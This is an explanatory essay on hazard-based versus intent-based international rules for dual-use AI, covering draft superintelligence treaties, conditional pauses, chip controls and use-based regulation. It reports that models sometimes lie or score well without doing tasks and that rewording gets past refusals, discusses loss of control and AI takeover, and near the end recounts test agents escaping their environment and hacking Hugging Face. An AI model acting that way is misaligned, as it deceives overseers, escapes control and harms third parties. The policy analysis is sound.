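# Hazard-Based and Intent-Based International Regulation of Dual-Use AI

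## What it means to regulate a hazard or an intention

A dual-use technology has both beneficial and seriously harmful uses. For example, an artificial intelligence (AI) program that helps one chemist find a drug can help another find a poison. States have begun to discuss international rules for the most powerful AI systems. Some people think the technology is dangerous regardless of who builds it or why, so states should control its development by treaty. Others want rules against harmful uses and malicious actors, with careful developers governed by their own public commitments and national law. The two sides disagree partly about facts, such as how often AI does damage that nobody intended, and partly about a much older question, whether a legal rule should attach to the thing or the person.

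Export-control lawyers use "dual-use" more narrowly, for items with both civilian and military applications. The Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 42 countries coordinate their export controls, uses the term in this sense. In AI policy, as the Observer Research Foundation (2024), an Indian think tank, observed, people increasingly use it to mean a potential to benefit or harm humanity. This broader sense covers use by fraudsters and home laboratories as well as armies. Governments have not agreed that the label fits AI. *Double-edged tech*, a mid-2024 briefing from the Centre for Future Generations, reported that none of the widely accepted multilateral frameworks explicitly classified advanced AI as dual-use. President Biden's executive order on AI, which his successor revoked, referred to "dual-use foundation models", but the EU's AI Act does not use "dual-use" for AI models.

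The dispute is mostly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number of American firms building them at five to ten, at a cost of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Training gives these models general skills, such as chemistry or programming, that can be used for many purposes. Someone who asks for the weak point in a piece of server software may own the server or may be planning to break into it, and the wording of the request can be identical. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) points out that whether the answer does harm depends on who asked and why, and that a model's protections currently have no access to that information. Designing a system for a peaceful purpose does not rule out harmful use. *The LLM Mirage*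 (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) cites research in which AI built for drug discovery was repurposed and generated thousands of potentially lethal compounds, many of them absent from regulators' watchlists.

### The object and the person

A hazard-based rule applies because of what a technology is or can do, whatever the purpose of the person who holds it. An intent-based rule applies because of the purpose or conduct of the person who develops, holds or uses the technology. If an inspector can check compliance by examining the object (weighing the uranium, counting the chips, testing whether the model can write a working computer virus), the rule is hazard-based. If a court has to find out what somebody was trying to do, or at least what they did, it is intent-based. Inspectors cannot enforce a hazard-based rule without access to the object, whereas a court may be unable to establish intent even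 with full access.

Under these definitions, a rule is classified by what triggers it, not by what it requires once it applies. For example, California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. That trigger is hazard-based, though crude, and whether such thresholds work is a separate dispute. But the bill's main duties were to write a safety plan and to take reasonable care against mass casualties or damage above $500 million, and reasonable care is a standard of conduct.

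Sorting rules into hazard-based and intent-based does not appear to be an established legal distinction, and writers on AI policy usually classify rules in other ways. Ball and Ramakrishnan, for instance, divide them into rules on models, rules on uses and rules on large developers as companies. They prefer the company rules, with a trigger such as yearly spending on AI research. Spending is neither a property of a model nor a purpose, so their proposal fits neither category well. Spending works best as a proxy for hazard, because it identifies developers who are likely to be building something dangerous, whatever their motives.

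Some definitions contain both tests. Gupta and Reddie define the weaponization of AI as "the intentional employment or objective immediate capability" of a system to cause harm, to give one side an asymmetric advantage in conflict, or to help materially with either. The intent test distinguishes the terrorist from the toxicologist. They add the capability test because intent is hard to prove and not enough for prevention, so a system that can design new pathogens counts as weaponized whatever its developer says it is for. Because meeting either test is enough, the definition also covers the toxicologist's model if it is capable enough. Gupta and Reddie narrow the definition by requiring that the harm be immediate or a small modification away, so a crop-monitoring model that would need substantial retraining to find military targets does not qualify. The biological and chemical weapons treaties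 combine the tests differently, through a "general purpose criterion" that bans every agent or chemical except in types and quantities that permitted purposes justify.

### Hazard and risk in chemical law

The term "hazard-based regulation" also appears in a different debate, about chemicals. There, hazard is a substance's intrinsic potential to cause harm. Risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity, so it also depends on exposure, meaning how much of the substance reaches people, by what route and for how long. Under a hazard-based rule, regulators restrict a substance because it can cause cancer, whereas under a risk-based rule they compare the dose that causes cancer with the dose people get.

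In *The codification of hazard and its impact on the hazard versus risk controversy*, Doe, Boobis and colleagues (2021) object to schemes that classify chemicals only as hazardous or not hazardous, because the dose needed to produce tumours varies between carcinogens by a factor of up to a billion. One of the paper's ten authors worked for the pesticide maker Syngenta. The campaign group ChemSec, in *Hazard and risk in EU chemicals legislation* (2026), defends broad restrictions on the most harmful substances, arguing that they remove the exposure without a detailed calculation for each use.

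Neither the hazard-based nor the risk-based approach to regulating chemicals depends on what the chemical's owner wants. By the test of the inspector and the court, both therefore count as hazard-based, because exposure is a physical fact and a manufacturer's good intentions do not make a carcinogen safer. The AI counterpart of a risk-based chemical rule would take into account what a model can do, how many people can use it, how easily thieves could copy it and what machinery it controls. Such a rule need not mention anyone's purpose, so a hazard-based AI rule can treat a model locked in a laboratory differently from one that anybody can download.

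### Inputs, development and use

Baker (2024), in *International law and advanced AI*, identifies three things that binding international controls could target. States could prohibit particular uses, as the EU's AI Act prohibits social scoring. They could control development, for example by requiring safety tests before release, or notice to other states, or even their approval, before a large training run. Or they could control industrial inputs, above all computing chips, because officials can count, track and withhold them.

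Rules on use roughly correspond to regulating intention, and other rules to regulating hazard, but there are exceptions in both directions. Export controls restrict access to a technology, yet they can depend on intention. For example, a framework that the US Commerce Department issued in January 2025 (and announced within four months that it would rescind) gave trusted allies streamlined access to chips that "nations of concern" could not have. Because a chip is equally dangerous in any country, the framework was using the country of destination as a proxy for intention. Conversely, a ban on connecting AI to nuclear command systems is a rule on use, but it would apply to a general with good intentions because it prohibits the act regardless of motive.

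Baker goes beyond regulating uses because a use-based treaty would do much more against deliberate misuse than against malfunction. If the treaty permits AI to help run a power grid, and the system then fails in that role, nobody has broken the treaty.

### Accidents, misuse and structural risks

That objection rests on a division of AI risks by cause. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) found that analysts sorted these risks into misuse and accidents. In misuse, a person deliberately causes harm with an AI system. Accidents happen when a system behaves in unintended ways, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. The extreme case is loss of control, where a system acts in ways that neither its developer nor its user intended or can readily stop.

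Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought that dividing risks into accidents and misuse left out structural risk, in which a technology changes people's situation so that reasonable decisions lead to disaster. Their example is the European railways before 1914. The trains ran as designed and nobody misused them, but interlocking timetables left governments with fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilization. On one prominent reading, which historians still debate, this helped to bring on the First World War and widen it. AI might create a similar risk by making surveillance good enough to find a rival's hidden missiles, which could push even a defensive state to escalate first in a crisis. *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025) still uses the same three categories.

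Real cases do not fit neatly under either hazard or intention. When an Uber self-driving car killed someone in early 2018, commentators first blamed its vision software. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim in time for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched that brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the unit. The crash was an accident and no one acted with malice, but people had chosen most of what caused it.

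A rule against malicious purposes covers little beyond misuse. A hazard-based rule can also cover accidents, because it restricts the object before anyone uses it. Structural risk is harder for both kinds of rule to address. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say that changing one actor's behaviour often barely changes such a risk, so they argue for norms and institutions that bind competitors jointly.

### Both kinds in existing law

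National law has long used both kinds of rule. Most serious crimes require a guilty mind, so a prosecutor in a murder trial has to prove more than that the accused caused a death. In common-law countries, strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities does not require one. A firm that blasts rock with explosives must pay for a neighbour's cracked walls even if it took every precaution, because the activity itself is dangerous. The firm may continue blasting, since strict liability determines who pays for harm but does not prohibit the activity.

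For harm that crosses borders, the nearest equivalent is the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001). The Commission is the UN body that drafts and codifies international law. Its articles cover lawful activities that risk causing significant harm to another state through their physical consequences, and a low probability of disaster is enough. The articles define risk objectively, so an activity can qualify even if the people running it did not know of the danger, provided a properly informed observer would have seen it. One of the Commission's examples, a weapons stockpile, shows the difference between hazard and intention. The articles can cover the danger that the stockpile will explode, because that danger comes from the explosives themselves. They do not cover the use of the weapons in war,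 because stockpiling weapons does not entail that anyone will fire them.

A state with such an activity on its territory must require prior authorization based on a risk assessment, including for activities already under way. The state's own duty is due diligence, which means making its best efforts, with more care the greater the danger, but not guaranteeing that no harm will occur. As in the California bill, a hazard triggers the rule, and the duty concerns conduct. The International Law Commission also declined to attach a list of dangerous activities, because a list would date quickly and because, outside a few fields such as nuclear energy and space, the risk depends mainly on the particular application, its context and how it is operated. Opponents of hazard-based AI rules could make the same argument.

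It is doubtful how far the articles would apply to AI. The Commission required a physical link between activity and harm, to exclude the effects of monetary and economic policy. A fire at a data centre would meet this requirement, but a model that crosses the border as a computer file and helps someone in the other country make a pathogen might well not. The articles are also not a treaty. Pemmaraju (2023), who was the Commission's special rapporteur on the subject, recalls in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* that the UN General Assembly "took note" of them.

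### A careful company and a malicious group

Suppose a company trains a very powerful model to design medicines. It tests the model, guards it well and intends to use it only for medicines. Meanwhile, a malicious group downloads a small existing model and adapts it to design a nerve agent.

An intent-based rule covers the group and leaves the company alone, which seems just, but somebody has to discover the group's purpose, preferably before the attack. A hazard-based rule covers the company, which may need a licence and inspections, or may have to stop, however good its intentions. Whether it also covers the group depends on what the rule measures. If it measures training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, the group's model falls below the threshold. This gap already exists in practice. Gupta and Reddie report that Ukraine's military deploys specialized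 models roughly a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models, on modest hardware. If the rule measures what a model can do, it covers the group's model, but also every equally capable copy in an honest laboratory, and inspectors would have to find them all.

If a thief copies the company's medical model and uses it to make a weapon, an intent-based rule applies to the thief but not to the company. If the model begins to act in ways that nobody intended and nobody can stop, there is no malicious person for the rule to apply to. A hazard-based rule might not have prevented this either, but it would at least have applied beforehand.

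Harm caused by a company's carelessness is hard to classify. Suppose a company skips its safety tests to beat a competitor to market, much as Uber's engineers switched off the brake. The company meant no harm, but calling the result an accident seems to understate its responsibility. In the discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one commenter placed negligent harm between accident and misuse. Another, Rohin Shah, replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing.

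Negligence law compares what such a company did with what a reasonable company would have done. That makes it intent-based in the wide sense, since liability depends on conduct, though a court doesn't have to find a bad motive. The hazard still matters, because a model that can design toxins requires much more care than a spell-checker. A negligence claim for damages generally has to wait until harm has occurred, which is too late if the harm is a pandemic. A legislature can impose the duty of care in advance, as SB 1047 would have done, but it then has to specify which developers owe it. That bill's criteria began with the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

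## The case for controlling the technology itself

A duty of care helps only if a developer who takes enough care can make the product safe. Some people think no developer can yet do this for superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. (Since September 2026 the US government has also used "Super Intelligence" as a name for AI in general.) If they are right, a careful company and a reckless one are building the same dangerous thing, and regulating them by their intentions makes little sense.

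Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, made the fullest version of this case and attached a complete draft treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, gave a shorter version for general readers. He runs ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for such a ban. The argument has five steps:

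1. Developers cannot specify a model's goals, or inspect them afterwards.
2. A sufficiently capable system with the wrong goals would be catastrophic, whoever built it.
3. So a developer's good intentions do not reduce the danger enough.
4. If one country holds back, the next developer takes the lead.
5. So the control must be international.

### What the premises rest on

Modern AI models are produced by an automated training process, not written line by line by engineers. The process adjusts hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers, called weights, until the model does well in training. Nobody can identify a model's goals by inspecting its weights, or give it a goal by editing them. Miotti cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that people understand perhaps 3% of what happens inside a model. Scher and colleagues add that developers have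 not solved easier problems either. Users can still get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse by changing how they word a request, and models sometimes lie or find ways to score well on a task without doing it.

This is good evidence that developers do not fully control what they train. It does not show that the gap will persist, and Scher and colleagues say they are offering intuitions on this point, not a full defence. Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, rejected the premise altogether in *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* (Persuasion, 2026), a reply to Miotti. He argued that computers have no goals beyond their instructions, so a system that departs from its instructions merely has a bug. But a bug that makes a very capable system pursue the wrong thing is enough for premise 1, which doesn't require a machine to invent its own goals.

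On premise 2, Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive most of the disasters people associate with AI, including economic upheaval, wars and new biological weapons. They make an exception for a system that could permanently take power from people. Whatever the motives of the company that built it, such a system might kill everyone, either deliberately, to stop them from building a competitor, or incidentally, while pursuing a goal unrelated to human survival.

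Most of the dangerous technologies considered in Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) do damage because somebody wants to cause harm or has an incentive to. But the paper also allows for a technology with a hidden risk, whose discovery leads by default to devastation nobody intended. Nuclear physics came close to providing examples. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, physicists calculated whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and correctly concluded that it would not. Before the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test in 1954, they predicted a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the bomb's ingredients would stay largely inert. In neither case could good intentions have made up for a wrong calculation.

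AI fits the category imperfectly, since researchers have argued about its risks in public for years. But no one knows how capable a system has to be before it becomes dangerous, so a developer could build a dangerous one without realizing it.

Premise 4 is about lead times. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused but did nothing about other countries, the next developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up.

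### Which premises carry the weight

Steps 3 and 5 are conclusions, so the argument depends on 1, 2 and 4.

Suppose premise 1 is too pessimistic, and alignment (giving an AI the goals its developers intend) is laborious but feasible. Some developers hope to have AI do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues doubt this would work, because early systems may not be good enough to solve the problem and more capable ones may not be trustworthy enough. If it did work, good intentions would then matter, because a conscientious developer would do the work that a careless one might skip. But as Miotti points out, nothing would stop another company from skipping it. The argument would still support an international rule, but one that required every developer to use the method rather than banned the technology.

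Weakening premise 2 damages the argument more. If a misaligned system could cause great harm but people could switch it off and recover, AI would resemble aviation, where regulators learn from crashes. The draft treaty's unusual provisions, such as a halt that might last decades and the option of military strikes, all depend on a single failure being irreversible. Scher and colleagues doubt that better defences would make failures survivable, because some attacks, perhaps including biological ones, take far fewer resources to mount than to stop. This is a reasonable point about weapons, but it less obviously bears on whether one AI system could overpower everybody.

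If premise 4 is wrong, only the international part of the conclusion fails, because a country with a ten-year lead could control the danger for a decade through its own laws. The premise also poses a problem for its proponents because it is an equally good reason to race. Scher and colleagues note that Elon Musk has indicated he builds AI partly because others would do so without him. Anyone who uses premise 4 to argue for a treaty, rather than a race that the most careful developer tries to win, must also believe that states could make a treaty work.

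The argument doesn't require any of its premises to be certain. Scher and colleagues say many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%. They say governments strictly regulate nuclear plants to prevent accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and far less deadly. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task.

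But whether a 10% risk justifies a halt also depends on the benefits that would be lost. Kaplan argues that the AI that could design a deadly virus could also design a vaccine against it, and that self-driving cars could prevent most of the million or more road deaths each year. The draft treaty explicitly allows for self-driving cars, but the vaccine example might count against it if designing a universal vaccine requires a more general model than the treaty would let anyone train.

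### Prohibition

In October 2025 a short public statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The second condition would let the public refuse superintelligence even if scientists thought it safe. Tens of thousands of people signed the statement, and Miotti lists among the supporters President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, President Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and Admiral Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. The statement did not say how anyone would enforce the ban.

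*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) was one earlier attempt at a legal text. States would ban all AI systems, civilian or military, above one level of training compute and regulate those above a lower level. They would rehearse emergency shutdowns, set up a hotline and meet every year in Geneva to review the ban's limit. Enforcement was the weak point, because states would report their own large concentrations of chips and negotiate in good faith over an agency to check them. That agency could eventually lift the ban if it found compelling evidence that it could build the banned systems safely.

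Scher and colleagues' draft treaty fills in most of what that text left open. Under Article I, states promise not to develop or deploy superintelligence. They also promise not to permit work that materially advances toward it, because nobody knows which step would produce it. Article II defines superintelligence by capability, as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Under the same article, unauthorized development beyond the treaty's limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". A company could therefore breach the treaty even if it was only trying to build a better translator. Although the clause refers to an aim, inspectors do not have to prove one, so the rule is hazard-based in practice.

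Article III makes the United States and China the first members of an Executive Council that acts only by consensus. Each can also veto the decisions of the technical body that runs the system day to day. In an emergency, the head of that body can tighten the limits immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion version published with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would instead create an international agency with a 15-seat council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would hold seats, and other states would elect the remaining ten. The council would make most decisions by majority vote.

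Articles IV to VII deal with training and chips. States ban training runs above a compute limit, and smaller runs within a middle band need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. Running existing models remains legal. Within 120 days, every sizeable cluster of AI chips must be in a declared facility, although private owners can keep their chips and large data centres can stay where they are. The technical body tracks new chips from fabrication to installation, and member states normally refuse to sell them to outsiders. Inspectors use cameras, power measurements and repeat runs of declared jobs to check what the chips are doing. If they cannot tell, the owner must switch the chips off.

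Articles VIII and IX restrict research. Article X protects whistleblowers, with asylum if necessary, and allows inspections of suspected secret sites on 24 hours' notice. Each inspection needs the council's consensus. This is a serious gap because the council has only two members, so either country can block an inspection of itself. The draft partly makes up for this by giving both countries all the technical body's data and leaving them free to use their own satellites and spies. Majority voting in the companion version would remove the veto, but the United States and China might not join on those terms.

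If any state, member or not, appears to be building superintelligence, Article XII allows other states to sabotage the work, seize chips or destroy hardware by military force. They must try sanctions and diplomacy first if there is time, and must publish the purpose of any attack and the conditions for ending it. Members agree not to treat such an attack as aggression. The draft bases this on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to cases where an armed attack occurs, and international lawyers dispute how far it permits force beforehand. A state that never joined would be unlikely to accept that an unfinished computer program was an armed attack.

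The remaining articles cover disputes, tests of permitted models, amendments and withdrawal. A state can leave with a year's notice, but must first give up or disable its large chip clusters, and others can still use force against it afterwards. The restrictions might end once alignment researchers had a years-long record of success, there was agreement that their methods work, and strong protections against misuse were in place. Scher and colleagues expect this to take a long time, possibly decades. They concede that no government is ready to sign, and sketch a gradual route that starts with joint declarations and information exchanges. In 2026 they presented the paper, without the treaty text, at a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI.

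Miotti's June 2026 essay is less detailed and milder about enforcement, naming export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation. He wants the United States to ban superintelligence at home and then seek an agreement abroad. He answers the objection that great powers will never cooperate by saying that people said the same about nuclear non-proliferation, yet no one has detonated a nuclear weapon in conflict since 1945. That is the wrong record to cite for a technology whose mere creation is supposed to be the disaster, because it concerns use, and several states have built nuclear weapons in the meantime. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026), published in Time in September, he urges governments not to wait for another warning shot.

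### Why the draft restricts research

Limiting chips alone would not work for long, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation required falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a model that needs 27,000 chips today would need about 1,000 of the same chips in three years. Inspectors would have to look for ever smaller clusters, and eventually for home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

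Progress can also come in jumps that give inspectors no warning. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. Researchers might also find a way to build AI that needs few chips.

Article VIII therefore covers better ways of training general-purpose models, methods for spreading training over many small sites, and improvements in the design and manufacture of AI chips. A division of the technical body would sort this research into what states must monitor and what they must ban. States could not fund, publish or teach the banned research. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain unrestricted unless it advances general cognitive abilities.

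That boundary will not stop every general advance, because some come from work that looks like a particular application. The transformer, for example, came out of work on machine translation. The technical body can redraw the boundary as it learns, but it would be deciding which scientific ideas are too general before anyone knows what they lead to.

Each country sets up an agency that enforces the ban and can punish violators. American and Chinese officials interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors inside risky organizations. Scher and colleagues think this monitoring is manageable because the leading companies employ only around 5,000 technical staff, perhaps hundreds of them critical. They are less confident about monitoring a few people who pursue an unconventional idea on ordinary computers.

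### A pause when danger signs appear

Some people accept that the technology is dangerous but would let development continue until there is evidence against a particular model. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals made since 2023 and recommends a conditional treaty of this kind. Government AI safety institutes would test each model above a compute threshold periodically during training, with access to its inner workings. If an institute found an unacceptable risk, the state would have to ensure that development paused. Accredited private auditors would check each developer's security and management, and cloud providers would have to run know-your-customer checks and report computing use.

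The treaty would cover both civilian and military models, and Scholefield and colleagues say it would need both the United States and China. It is hazard-based because a dangerous test result would stop a company whether its intentions were good or malicious. Yet the tests would count misuse as a danger, so a model could fail because of what other people might do with it.

It isn't clear what happens when a test is inconclusive. Scholefield and colleagues write that the institutes should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. But the pause follows only if an institute determines that the risk is unacceptable, which puts the burden on the institute. The difference matters because, as they also report, testing is an immature science and the UK's institute has said its tests cannot certify a system as safe. Institutes could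 require a developer to submit a safety case, a structured argument that risks stay below a set level, which is already used in other dangerous industries. If they always required one, the treaty would be much closer to a ban with an exemption for developers who could show that their risks were low enough.

Scher and colleagues object that waiting for signs of danger means acting too late. Nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, inspectors would have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains a new one, and by then there would be more chips to find. Supporters of a ban and supporters of a conditional pause therefore disagree largely about whether a model would show measurable signs of danger while people could still stop it. Scholefield and colleagues think that the public and politicians may act only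 after concrete harm, and would start by requiring companies to report such harm.

### Supervised development

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes letting AI development continue under inspection. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities and promotes nuclear energy, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Like the IAEA, his International AI Agency would combine oversight with promotion. It would set standards for training frontier models, check that countries followed them, and spread access to the benefits.

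A Secure Chips Agreement would give the agency its leverage. Members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that did not meet the agency's standards. Belfield thinks this could work because so few companies make what AI developers need. Many steps in the chip supply chain have one to three suppliers, whereas each of the dual-use nuclear goods under international export controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Chips also go out of date within a few years, so a country could not leave the agreement and rely on a stockpile for long.

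Under the agreement, American export controls would depend on whether the buyer's country had an approved system for supervising AI, rather than on the buyer's nationality as a proxy for its intentions. In principle, China could qualify.

Belfield expects the agency to begin with American allies and without China, because of general hostility, Chinese anger over the existing chip controls and Western fears of espionage. This is hard to reconcile with premise 4. Without China's agreement, the scheme has to slow Chinese developers by denying them chips. Belfield admits that export controls encourage smuggling, homegrown chips and methods that need less computation, although he judged in 2024 that smuggling was small and Chinese self-sufficiency years or decades away. He also concedes that other countries may resent a division between those allowed the best chips and those not. The scheme assumes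 that better AI will keep requiring more computation, and he says it would be much less attractive if that changed.

Supervision also requires supervisors to know what a safe training run looks like. Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows how to align advanced AI, including regulators and international standards bodies. If they are right, Belfield's agency would be inspecting against a standard that does not exist yet. He would answer that nuclear inspectors also started with limited rules and extended them over decades. That is true, but it is reassuring only if the early mistakes are survivable, which is the issue in premise 2.

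### Banning something that does not exist

Kaplan objects that governments cannot ban something nobody has built. He says no test separates today's systems from superintelligent ones, and no one can tell which research leads to them. An effective ban would therefore have to stop all related research and withdraw the leading models from sale. Counting data centres from space would not help either, since a large one might be used to mine bitcoin or stream films. He would instead regulate what people do with AI.

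In 1995, states agreed on a protocol against blinding laser weapons before any army had used them in war. Scher and colleagues cite it as a precedent, and it does show that governments can prohibit a technology that is not yet in use. The similarity to superintelligence largely ends there. The protocol prohibits using or transferring lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, but not research, testing or possession. It also does not cover lasers made for another purpose, such as finding the range of a target. That makes it largely an intent-based rule, because it depends on what the designers were trying to make. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such wording would not stop anyone from building the weapon by accident, which is what they most want to prevent. Negotiators also knew exactly what a blinding laser would do, whereas nobody can describe superintelligence that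 precisely.

The draft avoids this problem because it does not require anyone to recognize superintelligence. Inspectors would measure computation and check what the chips in data centres are doing, so a bitcoin miner would face little more than an inspection. This answers the practical half of Kaplan's objection but confirms some of the rest. Superintelligence can be banned before it exists, but the ban also has to cover a wide range of other AI work. Contrary to Kaplan's prediction, existing models would stay in use. But developers could not train new models at the scale of the leading ones of 2025, even harmless ones, and a good deal of related research would stop. Scher and colleagues concede that their definition of AI may be too broad and needs refining so that it clearly excludes things like spellcheckers.

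### Free inquiry and authoritarian power

The wider the area of research the treaty covers, the more science it restricts. Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research controversial and normally a bad idea. They say they propose them only because limits on chips would otherwise fail. They hope the damage outside AI would be negligible but admit that the restrictions within AI would have to be somewhat broad.

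The precedents that Scher and colleagues cite give their draft treaty mixed support. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, even in a private office. The rule's constitutionality remains unsettled because in 1979 the government dropped its case against a magazine that planned to publish the principle of the hydrogen bomb. US arms-export rules held back private work on encryption until 1996, but opponents of the draft could cite this example just as easily. In 1975, biologists at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed not to carry out certain genetic experiments, but the agreement was voluntary. In a footnote, Scher and colleagues go further and suggest that states explore treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. A prosecutor in such a case would have to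 prove intent, even though the treaty's limits on states would not depend on it.

The treaty would also create tools that a repressive government could use. Scher and colleagues name centralized computing, monitoring of training runs and tracking of researchers, but argue that the alternative is worse. If a company succeeded in building a superintelligence that obeyed the company, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. This argument is consistent with premise 1, since they think success is unlikely and are only asking what would follow from it. But the comparison works only if superintelligence is coming fairly soon. If it is a long way off, the world would accept decades of surveillance to avoid a concentration of power that was not about to happen.

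They suggest keeping the new powers narrow, transparent and under the control of several countries. But the draft gives the leading role to two countries, one of which, China, is already an authoritarian state. Chinese officials would help decide who may train a model in California, and would interview American researchers about their work. A researcher's home government may supervise these interviews to prevent misconduct, which gives some protection to an American but very little to a Chinese scientist who has reason to fear their own government.

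## The case for acting against misuse and trusting careful developers

People oppose such a treaty for different reasons. Some think AI does harm mainly through how people use it, so the law should govern use. Others mainly fear terrorists and hostile states, and want to keep advanced chips and powerful models away from them. The US government says each country should make its own rules and give developers room to build. People who accept one of these arguments often reject another.

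### Rules on use, and defences where attacks land

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out the use-based argument most fully in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which spread slowly through the economy. They add in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. They think regulators are right to focus on how people use AI rather than how companies develop it, with a few exceptions such as transparency requirements.

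One reason is the problem Wybitul described, that a model cannot tell who is asking or why. In phishing, for example, a criminal tricks someone by email into handing over a password. The criminal might use a model to search social media for a company's employees, pick out those who post personal details, write each of them a friendly message, and then log in to their accounts. Narayanan and Kapoor say no single step is inherently malicious, because the purpose of the steps is clear only from the attacker's program, which links them. That is true of writing the email, which could pass for marketing, but less true of logging in with other people's passwords. Developers could give the model more information about its users to help it judge their intentions, but other criminals could then steal that personal data.

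Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put the main defences at the point of attack. Email filters and browser warnings stop phishing whether a person or a machine wrote the message. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen their orders, and governments can track dangerous materials. The Ploughshares Monitor's *The dilemma of dual-use AI* (2023) similarly argues that existing controls on chemical weapons would still hinder anyone who tried to make the compounds that the repurposed drug-discovery AI suggested.

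Narayanan and Kapoor call this approach resilience, which means preparing so that attacks and accidents do less damage. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, their later essay for the same institute, proposes using AI to look for weaknesses in schools, hospitals and power grids, and paying people who report software flaws. Their precedent is the fuzzer, a program that feeds software huge numbers of unusual inputs to find its flaws. Fuzzers have long been far better at this than people, and anyone can download one, yet they became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have fuller access to the systems they test. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the internet's early years were rougher, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites.

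They also cite a US bill that changed from hazard-based to intent-based before it passed. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making instructions on the internet. The version Congress eventually passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime through their instructions. This is a good precedent for information that can help somebody destroy a building, but a weaker one for a model that could help somebody start a pandemic.

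### The case against restricting access

Nonproliferation means limiting who can hold a dangerous technology, for instance through export controls, licences or a ban on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose it for AI. They estimate that restrictions would delay proliferation by a few months at most, because publicly available models are only that far behind the best ones. Many organizations already publish their methods, and governments can easily afford to train a leading model. Nuclear nonproliferation had a physical bottleneck, enriched uranium, and still required decades of diplomacy and some military confrontation. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI has no such bottleneck, whereas Belfield's proposal depends on chips being one.

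To gain more time, governments would have to restrict open-weight models, then online access to capable models, and perhaps eventually research and the movement of researchers. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty supports this prediction because it bans some research and monitors researchers. Concentrating AI in a few companies would also make failures spread further. If thousands of products rely on the same model, one flaw affects them all, as happened when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

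Restrictions can weaken defenders too. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, Hugging Face could not defend itself with the leading models from OpenAI or Anthropic, because the Trump administration had made the companies limit their models' cybersecurity abilities as a condition of release. Hugging Face used Chinese models instead. The limits hampered Hugging Face because they applied to defenders as well as attackers. A rule that gave verified defenders full access could have avoided this.

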